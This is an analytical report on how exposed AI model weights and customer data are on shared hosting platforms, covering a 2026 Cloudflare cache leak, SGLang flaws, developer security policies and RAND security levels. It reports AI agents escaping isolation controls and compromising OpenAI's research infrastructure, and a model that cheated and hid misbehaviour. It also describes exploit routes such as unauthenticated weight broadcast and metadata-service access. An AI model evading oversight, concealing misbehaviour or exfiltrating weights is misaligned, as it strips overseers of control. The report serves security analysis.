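Limiting customers to text-only access does not always keep their data separate, as a leak at Cloudflare showed in 2026. Cloudflare sells access to open models through Workers AI. It chooses and loads the models, and customers send prompts, much as a frontier developer's customers do. Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, one of the models, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, returned material from other customers' requests in 155 responses. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers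 AI model* (2026) attributes the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, an open-source inference engine (the program that loads a model's weights and uses them to answer requests).

The leaked material came from the KV cache. As a model processes a prompt, it computes two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, and the engine stores them so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token it generates. The engine divides this memory into pages and assigns them to requests as needed. Hundreds of requests share the same physical cache, according to Cloudflare's August 2026 engineering post *Smaller, faster, safer*.

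Cloudflare also divides the work between two groups of machines. Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov, in *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, describe how prefill servers read the prompt and fill the cache, while decode servers receive the cache and write the answer. Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) and Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, reconstruct what went wrong between the two from Cloudflare's report:

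1. Cloudflare accepted prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on the prefill servers had room for only 681,280.
2. When a longer prompt arrived, SGLang marked it as rejected and replaced it internally with a placeholder one token long.
3. A later check tested whether the request had finished, when it should have tested whether SGLang had rejected it. The request therefore continued.
4. The prefill server wrote one page of cache, for the placeholder. The decode server read all the pages it had reserved for the full prompt.
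5. The engine doesn't erase pages between requests, so the unwritten ones still held keys and values from other people's recent prompts. The model processed them as if they belonged to the new prompt and wrote a fluent answer containing other customers' data. The customer received it with the code for a successful request.

Cloudflare had known about the mismatch before launch but expected SGLang to refuse prompts that were too long. Its tests checked status codes and streaming, and nobody compared the answers with the prompts. Another SGLang user had publicly reported the bug on 6 July but described it as a fault that produced nonsense. Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic recognised the leak and reported it on 8 September. Cloudflare reproduced it within 25 minutes of declaring an incident the next day, withdrew the model, and restored a corrected version less than six hours later.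 The public status page recorded only increased errors, and the full account appeared almost seven weeks later.

According to Cloudflare, the affected requests looked like normal use with long prompts, and it found no sign that anyone had exploited the bug on purpose. An attacker who knew about the bug would have needed only an ordinary account and a prompt longer than 681,280 tokens, but apparently could not have chosen whose text came back.

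### Why the leak did not include the weights

The weights were in the same accelerators' memory as the cache, but Cloudflare describes the two as separate demands on that memory. The faulty step followed a list of cache pages. It read the correct pages too early, before new data had overwritten the old, and nothing in the bug would have directed it to the region that held the weights. This explanation is an inference from the published mechanism. A bug that let a request read any address in memory would be more dangerous, but a thief would still need a way to get the exact weight values out through a model that outputs text.

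Nobody had much reason to look for GLM-5.3's weights either. Z.ai chose to publish them after two weeks of safety testing with security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The leak is good evidence that customers' text can cross the boundary on a text-only service, but much weaker evidence that weights can't, since no attacker was trying to take them.

Cloudflare had described a defence for the shared cache in its August post. The engine gives each page a tag that changes when the page goes to a new request, and it aborts any request whose tags don't match. This probably would not have caught the GLM-5.3 leak, because the pages belonged to the new request and only their contents were old. SGLang's developers now offer a check that compares the cache before and after it moves between servers, but it is off by default because it slows the service. They also found related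 faults that could let data from a cancelled request arrive late and end up in another request's cache. Cornelißen reports that these faults affected default configurations from early 2025 onwards, so Cloudflare was probably not the only service at risk.

OpenAI, a frontier developer, had a comparable leak on 20 March 2023. A change to its servers caused many cancelled requests to Redis, the same kind of data store that Wiz later reached at Replicate. As cside recounts, the cancellations triggered a bug in redis-py, an open-source library, and some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's chats. The details differ from Cloudflare's case, but in both, software reused a shared object at the wrong moment and showed one customer's text to another. Neither leak gave anyone a command line or a credential that could lead to the weights.

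### An inference engine can also give away a model

On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, published six flaws in the SGLang engine that had no patches at the time. One of them, CVE-2026-15978, let a remote attacker copy all of a model's weights if the operator had not set any access keys. The attacker could tell the engine to broadcast the weights and then start the transfer, using a function presumably meant for copying a model between the operator's own machines.

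A customer of a well-run public service should never reach those controls, because the provider's front end stands between the customer and the engine. An attacker already inside the internal network might reach them, as Wiz reached the open services at SAP. If an engine were left open like this, the attacker wouldn't need root on the machine that holds the model, because the engine would send the file.

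One server can hold a complete copy of a large model's weights. Cloudflare compresses GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, from 705 GB to 421 GB and spreads it over eight accelerators, which commonly fit in one server. It uses the compressed version to write answers and the larger one to read prompts, so the group of servers for each stage holds a complete copy. Frontier developers don't publish the sizes of their closed models, but any developer that separates the two stages this way also needs complete weights in both places.

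### Customers who can run code after all

Many frontier services now include a tool that lets the model write and run programs. A customer can ask it to run almost anything, which puts the customer in a position closer to that of a tenant on Replicate. OpenAI's documentation describes its code interpreter's environment as a fully sandboxed virtual machine, and Anthropic's describes its equivalent as a container without internet access. Neither description establishes how well the sandboxes are separated from the machines that hold the weights. Judging by cost, a provider has little reason to run the sandboxes on those machines, because a short Python program doesn't need an accelerator.

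If the sandbox runs on a different machine from the model, an attacker who escapes it reaches a machine without weights. The attacker's next step depends on the network and on any credentials stored on that machine, as it did at DigitalOcean. Rubrik's researchers got from the sandbox in Microsoft 365 Copilot to supporting systems in Azure, which shows that such an escape is possible on a service built around a frontier model. They did not report reaching the model.

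Fine-tuning usually gives customers less freedom, since they supply only examples and the provider keeps the resulting weights. But OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning, introduced in 2025, also let customers supply a short Python program to score the model's answers. OpenAI ran that program without network access. Services that accept finished adapters face a different risk. Another of the SGLang flaws was in the function that loads adapters, where a crafted pickle could run an attacker's commands. A provider that passed customers' adapters to that function would be exposed in the same way Hugging Face was when Wiz uploaded its altered GPT-2.

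A file or web address sent as data can make a server do things that would normally require running code on it. According to CERT/CC, one of SGLang's functions for generating images and other media did not check the image addresses in requests. An attacker could use an address to make the server read its own files or contact internal services, including the cloud's metadata service, without uploading a program. The 2026 intruder at Hugging Face began in a similar way.

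Some clouds also let customers bring whole models. Bedrock can import a customer's weights if the model has a supported architecture, while Vertex AI and SageMaker accept customers' containers. These customers don't load anything into Claude or Gemini, but they use the same company's cloud. The services are kept separate by the identity and network rules that failed in several of the cases above. On Vertex AI, Unit 42 used a customer's deployment to reach Google's private software images, but didn't reach Gemini's weights.

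### Code written by the developer's own models

The largest source of untrusted code at a frontier developer may be its own models, which write and run programs during training and testing, often with tools that need network access. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion had first circumvented the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure.

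This is the closest public parallel to a tenant escape inside a frontier developer. OpenAI does not say there whether the compromised parts held weights. However, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the incident the company paused frontier inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. Frontier models and risky code were therefore in the same clusters, though perhaps on different machines.

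OpenAI's repairs address faults like those at SAP and Hugging Face. It now requires stronger isolation for code that a model writes and for software that could be compromised while processing a model's output. It removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when it doesn't need them. It also redesigned the network so that compromising one program should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet altogether, as it announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026.

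These measures apply to research systems. OpenAI can't disconnect a service for paying customers in the same way, because the service has to accept outside requests and return answers. OpenAI expected outsiders to use its customer-facing machines, so it may always have separated them more strictly. But those machines may also have shared some of the services that OpenAI later removed from research, and the August account doesn't give enough detail to tell.

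### Parts that frontier services share with other platforms

Frontier developers don't build everything themselves, so a flaw in common software could affect them along with smaller platforms. It is hard to establish how often this happens because they publish little about their serving systems. Cloudflare runs its production traffic on the SGLang engine, but Cloudflare serves open models. Safety's *Sglang* includes release notes for an early-2025 version of SGLang that credit a team from xAI, the developer of Grok, for its contributions. xAI therefore probably used the engine for something, but the notes don't show that it uses SGLang to serve Grok.

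The table separates what companies have disclosed from what the disclosures merely suggest.

| Shared part | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | Cloudflare uses SGLang; xAI has contributed to it | xAI may use it for its closed models; other developers' engines probably share caches in similar ways |
| Accelerator software | OpenAI and Anthropic use NVIDIA accelerators; Anthropic and Google also use Google's own chips | A flaw in NVIDIA's container software could affect the NVIDIA machines, if an attacker can choose a container image |
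| Kubernetes | OpenAI described research clusters of up to 7,500 nodes in 2021 | The systems that serve customers use it too |
| Open-source packages | ChatGPT depended on redis-py in 2023 | A tampered package from a public registry could reach a machine that holds weights |
| Staff credentials | OpenAI gives authorised staff access to interfaces for its models' parameters | Someone who stole such a credential could get closer to the weights than a customer can |

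The last two rows probably matter more than the rest. Limiting customers to text-only access does not stop an attacker who comes in through a supplier or an employee's laptop, and a thief who wants a frontier model has good reason to try those routes first. The internal systems therefore resemble the broken platforms most, and they are also the systems outsiders can see least.

### How the developers say they protect weights

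OpenAI's framework lists multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person and detailed logging as controls on access to weights. Staff who use an interface to the parameters face rate limits and monitoring. The measures against insiders also include running models in sandboxes with "restricted egress by default", though OpenAI gives no figure for the restriction.

Anthropic introduced comparable measures in May 2025, as part of more than 100 security controls. Two people have to authorise access to the weights, staff computers run only approved programs, and the company limits the bandwidth out of the environments where weights are kept, though it called these limits preliminary at the time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the security of model weights, alongside sandboxing, among the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's own models.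 Anthropic thus treats the model as a party that might try to move the weights, and the bandwidth limits work against it as well as against a human thief.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties a model's protection to what the model can do, using the scale from RAND's study of weight security. The scale runs from SL1, enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, meant to withstand the top operations of the most capable states. For models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological and other weapons, Google recommends Security Level 2+, which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. Those measures may include background checks, a permanent response team and a rule to process untrusted inputs only in sandboxes. The sandbox rule is directly relevant to the danger from customers' files.

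Google recommends level 3 once its models have substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 once they can fully automate the work of any of its teams that improve AI. Level 3 is the first to include preventing data from leaving, and level 4 is the first to include isolating the weights. Google may apply these measures earlier, since it says its security often exceeds the recommended minimum. It also allows itself a lower level if, for example, its protection matches what other developers give similar models.

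Two of these measures are easy to overrate. An egress limit is useful only if the cap is low enough, and none of the three developers states its cap in these documents. A company could truthfully call a cap a restriction even if it let someone copy out a very large model within a day. Two-person approval protects the stored files from a single dishonest or hacked employee, but the machines that answer customers have already loaded the weights, so an attacker with root on one of them would not need approval.

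The three companies also differ in how openly they say which attackers they don't expect to stop. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that helps greatly with cyberattacks, but considers higher security levels probably unwarranted because defenders can adapt and stronger security would slow innovation. Anthropic aimed its 2025 controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Its underlying policy covered states' broad, untargeted campaigns but excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. OpenAI's framework doesn't name any class of attacker it excludes or any target security level, so outsiders have less to judge the company against.

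The policies are less clear about staff at the cloud companies. OpenAI defines the personnel it screens as employees and contractors, and does not mention the engineers of the companies whose machines it rents. Anthropic's 2025 policy, since revised, required the company to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's data centre, even if the partner's safeguards differed. That requirement didn't settle whether a cloud engineer with deep access to the machines would count as one of the excluded insiders. This matters in practice for a model on Bedrock, because Amazon employees administer the accounts that hold the weights.

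## What findings on tested platforms say about untested ones

Researchers have published findings on roughly a dozen AI services. The argument against shared hosting also depends on those findings holding for services that nobody has publicly tested, including those that serve frontier models. But the published cases are not a random sample. Most breaks become public only after a security firm picks a target, finds a fault and reports it to the provider, and each stage excludes some kinds of platform.

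### How a break becomes public

Breaking into a stranger's servers is a crime in most countries, so security researchers favour services where an ordinary account already lets them upload files or run code, such as platforms that host customers' models. Nobody can buy an account on a developer's internal clusters, or inside the part of Bedrock that holds another company's weights. The systems that matter most to a frontier developer are therefore nearly absent from the published cases, whether or not they are secure.

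Researchers' experience and a platform's fame also influence which platforms get tested. Wiz's researchers had come across Amazon's managed Kubernetes service so often that they had written a playbook of its common misconfigurations, which they followed at Hugging Face. Wiz also describes Hugging Face as one of the best-known companies of its kind. The team would have had less to work with, and less to write about, on an obscure platform with unfamiliar software.

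Security firms rarely publish failed attempts. TechTarget names three platforms that Wiz's team set out to test in 2024 and reports that the team broke into all three, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many other platforms the team had tried. Wiz's later work with the NVIDIA flaw comes closer to a rate because the escape worked on every major AI platform the team tested, though that result means little without the number of platforms.

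A report of a successful attack may also leave out attempts that failed. At Hugging Face, Wiz looked at the Inference API, Spaces and Inference Endpoints, a paid service that runs models on dedicated infrastructure, but it doesn't describe a separate break of Endpoints. A company with private weights would probably choose Endpoints over the free Inference API preview, yet it can't tell from the report whether Endpoints withstood the testing or had the same weakness. *Your Space is My Zone* is a useful exception, because it reports finding no isolation failures between applications on three model hubs.

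Researchers who find a vulnerability normally tell the provider and give it time to fix the problem before they publish. Hugging Face, Replicate, SAP and DigitalOcean all cooperated. The public may never learn of a vulnerability if the provider threatens to sue, or pays for the report on condition that it stays confidential.

When an organisation discovers an intrusion itself, publication depends even more on its willingness to disclose. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, disclosed two incidents it considered near-misses. In March 2026 attackers stole a key for running public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May other attackers probed its public systems and tried and failed to get internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, and many organisations would have kept quiet about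 incidents this small. Counting published incidents therefore makes candid organisations look less secure than secretive ones.

Researchers pick promising targets and leave out failed attempts, which makes AI platforms look weaker than they are. Confidential reports and unnoticed intrusions make them look stronger. The published cases don't show which effect is larger, so correcting for both could make the platforms look either weaker or stronger.

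### What the researchers' employers sell

Security companies gain publicity from this research. Wiz's article on Hugging Face ends with customer endorsements and an invitation to book a product demonstration. National CIO Review's *Google Finalizes $32B Acquisition of Wiz to Strengthen Cloud and AI Security* lists the Wiz team's discoveries, including the 2025 NVIDIA escape, as strengths of the platform that Google was buying. A well-known target also helps attract attention. The Information introduced the Hugging Face findings by noting that 50,000 organisations used the site, including Meta, Microsoft and Google.

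Wiz sells software that looks for insecure settings in cloud systems, so it benefits when companies worry about them. By the time Wiz published its findings in April 2024, Hugging Face had begun using Wiz's products to check its cloud configuration and scan for vulnerabilities. There is no sign that the sale affected the findings, but the research and the business were closely connected. Wiz's annual recurring revenue reportedly passed $1 billion in 2025 (Çıtak, 2026, *Google completes its largest-ever acquisition with $32 billion Wiz deal*).

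Wiz now also belongs to a cloud provider, Google, which announced on 18 March 2025 that it had agreed to buy the company for $32 billion in cash (Google, 2025). The purchase closed on 11 March 2026, according to *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026), an announcement by Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm that advised Google on the deal. Wiz did its 2024 research on Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP before the agreement, so Google's ownership can't explain those findings, but it matters more for future work. Google has promised to keep supporting Wiz's customers on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, according to CRN's *Google Closes $32B Wiz Acquisition*, so Wiz's researchers still have a reason to look for faults there. It isn't yet clear whether they will publish faults in Google's own services as readily.

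Unit 42 has a different interest, because its owner, Palo Alto Networks, competes with Wiz in cloud security. When Unit 42 reported the diverted uploads on Vertex AI in June 2026, it was criticising a product of Google, which had just bought Wiz. Tenable, Aqua Security and Orca Security, which found several of the faults at the large clouds, also sell security products.

None of this is a good reason to doubt the demonstrations. NVIDIA, SAP and Google all confirmed faults that these firms reported. Providers have some reason to play down faults and little to gain by confirming false reports.

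Claims about how common or serious the faults are need more evidence. A firm that sells protection benefits from a high estimate and chooses what to count, as it did with the figure of 37 per cent of cloud environments. Press reports can also make stronger claims than a firm's written account, as when The Information reported that the team had been able to read and edit customers' private models on Hugging Face.

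### Two views of the untested platforms

Wiz argues that its findings are "not unique to Hugging Face". It expects many AI platforms to struggle with tenant separation because they run customers' code and handle large amounts of data while growing faster than any earlier industry. Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, told TechTarget that containers don't separate tenants securely enough, since operators often misconfigure them and researchers keep finding new ways around them. Luttwak added that companies are adopting dozens or even hundreds of unfamiliar tools, with security as an afterthought.

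This argument is stronger than a count of broken platforms because it identifies a cause. If the faults come from running strangers' code, sharing machines and growing in a hurry, an untested platform that does all three should have similar faults. The 2025 research supports that prediction, since the platforms had little in common except that they used NVIDIA's software and ran customers' containers.

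This evidence gives much less support to conclusions about frontier developers. Luttwak reasoned from specialist AI providers to smaller companies with less expertise, saying "you can imagine a company that's not even that big". Generalising to larger and richer companies requires arguing in the other direction. Wiz also called for AI platforms to adopt security practices like those of the public cloud providers, which suggests it thought those providers were better protected.

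The opposing argument is that large developers and clouds employ bigger security teams and expose less to their customers. Microsoft makes a similar argument in defence of its virtual machines. The public findings fit this view reasonably well, since researchers usually got narrower access on the three largest clouds than on other platforms.

But a bigger security team also has more to defend, and attacks can come from sources other than customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents compromised parts of its research infrastructure, even though it is one of the richest AI companies. The opposing case therefore gives good reason to expect that a frontier developer has fewer and harder routes to its weights, but not that it has none.

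The two views mostly concern different systems, so they conflict less than they appear to. If a platform runs different customers' containers on shared machines, a customer has good reason to suspect faults like the published ones until the provider offers evidence of stronger isolation. A text-only frontier service is too different for those cases to show much about it, so outsiders need evidence from the service itself.

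### How much reassurance to take from silence

The lack of a published break is evidence that a system is secure only to the extent that people would have heard about a break.

The absence of published findings about a system is stronger evidence that it is secure when testing is more likely to expose a flaw. If 50 of 100 systems have an exploitable path to the weights, and testing would expose such a path 70 per cent of the time, there will be published findings about 35 of the vulnerable systems and none about the other 15. Those 15 make up 23 per cent of the 65 systems without published findings. If testing would expose a path only 10 per cent of the time, there will be findings about five vulnerable systems and none about the other 45. Then 45 of the 95 systems without published findings, or 47 per cent, are vulnerable, which is barely below the original estimate of 50 per cent.

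The general formula is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

probability of a path after silence = p × (1 − d) ÷ [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Here p is the starting estimate of the probability that a path exists, and d is the probability that the public would have learned of the path if it existed. The numerator covers vulnerable systems with no publicly known path, and the denominator covers all systems with no publicly known path. The formula assumes that nobody reports a path that doesn't exist.

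| Starting estimate | After silence, if d is 10% | After silence, if d is 40% | After silence, if d is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 13% | 7% |
| 50% | 47% | 38% | 23% |
| 80% | 78% | 71% | 55% |

All these inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for any AI developer. It is easy to overestimate d because someone has to test the system, the tester has to find the path, and the result has to become public. If the chance of a test is 20 per cent, and the chances of finding and publishing are 70 per cent each, then d is about 10 per cent. Skilled testers don't raise d much if very few of them have access to the system. By contrast, anyone can open an account on Hugging Face, and several teams have tested it.

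When d is low, people who disagreed at the start will still disagree, and neither side can cite the silence as support. Someone who trusts large security teams might move from 20 per cent to 18, and someone persuaded by Luttwak from 80 to 78.

A lack of reported flaws also becomes weaker evidence of security over time, because a test covers the system as it stood that week, and providers keep adding services and changing permissions. Wiz's 2024 report on Hugging Face, for example, did not cover the dataset workers through which an intruder got in in 2026.

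The lack of any reported theft of frontier weights through a shared platform is even weaker evidence. A thief has no reason to publicize a theft, so the public would learn of it only if the victim noticed and disclosed it.

### Bug bounties and audits

A developer that wants outsiders to treat a lack of reported flaws as evidence of security has to raise the chance that any flaws would become known. One way is to run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Its scope lists the systems they may test and what they may do there. A bounty that covers only a company's website and login pages could attract thousands of reports without revealing anything about the security of the machines that hold the weights.

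For weight security, the scope should state whether a customer may try to break out of the sandbox where a model runs code, and what they may do next if they succeed. To protect customers, providers have good reason to require researchers to stop at the first sign of other people's data, as Tenable's team did at Azure Health Bot. But research that stops there doesn't show whether the next barrier would have held.

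A developer could test its serving system publicly by building a copy with a worthless file in place of the weights and offering a large prize to anyone who retrieves the file. If many capable people tried and failed, and the developer published how many had tried and how far they got, the public would have a negative result, which security firms seldom publish. An ordinary bounty can also make a system safer, but the reports often stay private, so outsiders may learn nothing from it.

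Audits have a similar limitation. Many companies hire specialists to attack their systems in what is called a penetration test. Wiz mentions that Hugging Face was undergoing its annual test in April 2024, partly to check that its repairs had worked. Given the intrusion in 2026, an annual test evidently didn't catch everything that mattered. Other audits compare a company's controls with a written standard, so they can confirm that an access rule exists but not whether a determined attacker could get around it. Customers who ask may get a summary of either kind of audit, while the public usually gets a certificate at most.

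An auditor also needs a claim specific enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussion of auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify or refute. Cotra is writing about the danger of losing control of AI, for which there are no settled measurements. Weight security should be easier to audit, because an auditor can measure how much data leaves a network in a day or list the accounts that can open a file. But the developers' published policies don't state an egress cap to compare with the amount of data leaving the network.

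### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was receiving access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, which *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. These evaluators may get closer to the relevant systems than any security firm has, but most of them are there to study the models' behaviour.

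| Evaluator and company | Stated subject | Connection with theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | Possible, but its recent reports cover misalignment and the pace of AI research |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Testing models, their alignment and their safeguards | Possible if it also checks security commitments |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring | Indirect, through models that might try to take weights |
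| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Indirect, as above |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysing models' internal workings during training | None stated |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the company's alignment tests | None stated |

What OpenAI has outsiders test follows from how it defines external testing. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models to check claims about their capabilities and safeguards. That description doesn't cover the network and credentials around a model. Access is also limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December, with access to a handful of models and selected tests, and states that this is not comparable to an employee's access. Mowshowitz (2026),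 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is the most relevant of the four in scope. Six Apollo staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's controls, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. This work is relevant to a model that tries to copy its own weights, but not to a criminal with a stolen password.

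Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments, which at Anthropic include controls on access to weights. But it also says that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should be able to see. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which has recent experience of a tenant escape, about becoming an evaluator. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

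Evaluations from earlier in the year were even less relevant to the question. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but concerned the risk that AI agents inside those companies might act against their developers' wishes. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, the interface that programs use to query a model. METR reported that the model cheated and hid misbehaviour, but it could not inspect the network around the model, and judging OpenAI's containment was not part of the task. METR warned readers not to treat the exercise, which OpenAI had the right to review, as robust formal oversight. Thirteen days after METR published its results, OpenAI's agents, at least one of which ran on this model, began the campaign against Hugging Face.

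Even an evaluator with the right remit would have trouble publishing its findings. Anthropic's terms for evaluators have improved quickly. The company could have vetoed publication of the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it made no redactions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company has no veto over the reports of the METR team now on its premises. It can still redact them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions but omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic feared helping other developers. A report on weight security would face a stronger objection, since its details could help someone steal the weights.

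The public could still learn something from a report that kept the details secret. An evaluator could state whether it tried to reach the weights, from what starting point, how long it spent and whether it succeeded. One METR project comes close to this. METR reports that a staff member spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal systems for security and for monitoring its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company. These were not necessarily routes to the weights. But one person with inside access found them in only three weeks, so the lack of similar findings from outsiders is probably due largely to their lack of access.

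## Which hosting arrangement suits which weights

Owners of private models can rarely test a platform, and a clean public record is weak evidence that it is secure, so they have to choose hosting based on what they can judge. The most useful consideration is who would want the weights and what those people could do to get them. RAND's security levels, which Google already uses for its own targets, sort attackers this way.

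Published weights don't need to be kept secret, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of them. A company that serves a published model mainly needs to prevent tampering and protect its customers' prompts, and a shared platform may suit it well. The choice is harder when theft of the weights would harm their owner.

### Five levels of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could use each one. It then proposed measures for each security level, which add to those of the levels below it.

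| Level | Attackers it should stop | Copies of the weights | Shared hardware | Encryption of memory in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Mostly in ordinary clouds, behind access controls | Acceptable | No requirement |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | On servers only, never on laptops; the same rules for every copy | Acceptable | No requirement |
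| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | In a few central places; at most 20 people able to make more | No machine in common with another organisation or a less secure program | No requirement |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | In isolated setups with hardware limits on outgoing data | At least a separate room for the owner's machines | Confidential computing, when available |
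| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | On a completely isolated network, or inside special tamper-proof devices | None | The special devices never release the weights |

Shared hosting in an ordinary cloud data centre is good enough for SL2. From SL3 upwards, RAND wants the weights and their decryption keys kept on machines that no other organisation uses, with no third-party service able to access the weights. A company can meet both conditions by renting whole machines from a cloud provider but, on a strict reading, not by giving a readable model to a managed platform, even if nobody has ever broken into that platform.

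SL3 is also the first level designed to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

The levels are benchmarks for frontier developers, and RAND warns against treating them as a formal standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A hospital or manufacturer can still use the scale, but it has to work out which of these attackers would be interested in its model.

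### What a small team's success rules out

Each of RAND's classes of attacker can do whatever the weaker classes can. So if a small team with ordinary customer accounts crosses a boundary, the owner of a private model can't rely on that boundary against a criminal syndicate or a state. Wiz's researchers are more skilled than most hackers, so their success is weak evidence about what amateurs can do, but a syndicate or an intelligence agency can hire people just as good.

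The conclusion applies to particular services at particular times. It covers Hugging Face's Inference API and the machines that built its Spaces in early 2024, SAP AI Core between January and May 2024, and Replicate in January 2024. Wiz's work with the NVIDIA flaw, published in 2025, adds DigitalOcean's Paperspace and Replicate again, although neither breach of Replicate reached weights. The conclusion also covers Vertex AI's upload function before the fix that Unit 42 described in June 2026. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face fits the argument less well, because the intruding agents had far more computation than a small team could buy.

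These providers have since fixed the faults. A fix closes one known route, so the owner of the weights is in roughly the same position as with an untested platform, except that they now know how the provider responds to a vulnerability report. A boundary that a skilled team can cross may still stop amateurs, or slow a thief long enough for someone to notice.

At SL3, RAND also expects two independent layers of defence, each of which has to hold even if the other fails completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and if either fails, the whole system is counted as having failed. SL4 needs four such layers and SL5 needs eight. The platforms that Wiz broke into relied mainly on one barrier, so they would have fallen short of SL3 even if nobody had found the flaws.

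### Comparing the arrangements

The table compares four alternatives with the usual arrangement of containers on shared nodes. Each verdict is a judgement based on how the attack worked, because nobody has repeated these attacks against the alternatives. The last column assumes the owner encrypts the model before uploading it and controls the key.

| Recorded break | Virtual machine per tenant | Dedicated machines and account | Owner's own cluster | Confidential computing |
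|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape through NVIDIA's toolkit (Replicate, DigitalOcean) | Stops it, unless the virtual machine holds a shared credential | Limits it; the provider's control plane may still be common to all | Stops it | Stops theft from memory |
| Node credential from the metadata address (Hugging Face, 2024 and 2026) | No effect | Limits it, if the credential doesn't cover the owner's account | Stops outside tenants | Limits it; the intruder finds encrypted files |
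| Open internal services (SAP) | No effect | Limits it, if the network is separate too | Stops outside tenants | Limits it; training data on file shares stays exposed |
| Shared image registry (Hugging Face Spaces) | No effect | No effect, unless the registry is separate | Stops outside tenants | Limits it; an altered image gets no key |
| Shared request queue (Replicate, January 2024) | No effect | No effect, unless the queue is separate | Stops outside tenants | No effect on prompts in the queue |
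| Diverted uploads (Vertex AI) | No effect | No effect | Stops it, if the model never goes through the cloud | Limits it; the thief gets an encrypted file |
| Broad permissions within one customer's project (Vertex AI) | No effect | Limits it, if valuable models have their own account | No effect; colleagues can still reach the files | Limits it; other programs lack the key |
| Customers' leaked credentials (Hugging Face) | No effect | No effect | Limits it, if outsiders can't log in | Limits it; the credential doesn't open the key |
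| Main cost | Some memory and slower starts | Paying for idle accelerators | Hardware, power and security staff | Slower answers and more engineering |

Giving each tenant its own virtual machine is the cheapest improvement, and any platform that runs containers for untrusted customers should offer it. It helps only against attacks that break out of the container itself.

Dedicated machines help more if the storage, the image registry and the account that manages the machines are also separate from other tenants'. Before paying extra, the customer should ask which of the provider's credentials give access to both the customer's machines and other tenants', and where the customer's model is stored when it isn't running.

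The table makes the owner's own cluster look better than it is. Every row comes from a cloud service or a shared platform, so removing the other customers would inevitably stop most of the attacks. The owner also has to take over the patching, monitoring and emergency response that the provider used to do. RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the staff, whichever is larger. Few companies with one valuable model have a team that size. RAND thinks large, trusted security platforms are probably the better choice for small and medium-sized organisations.

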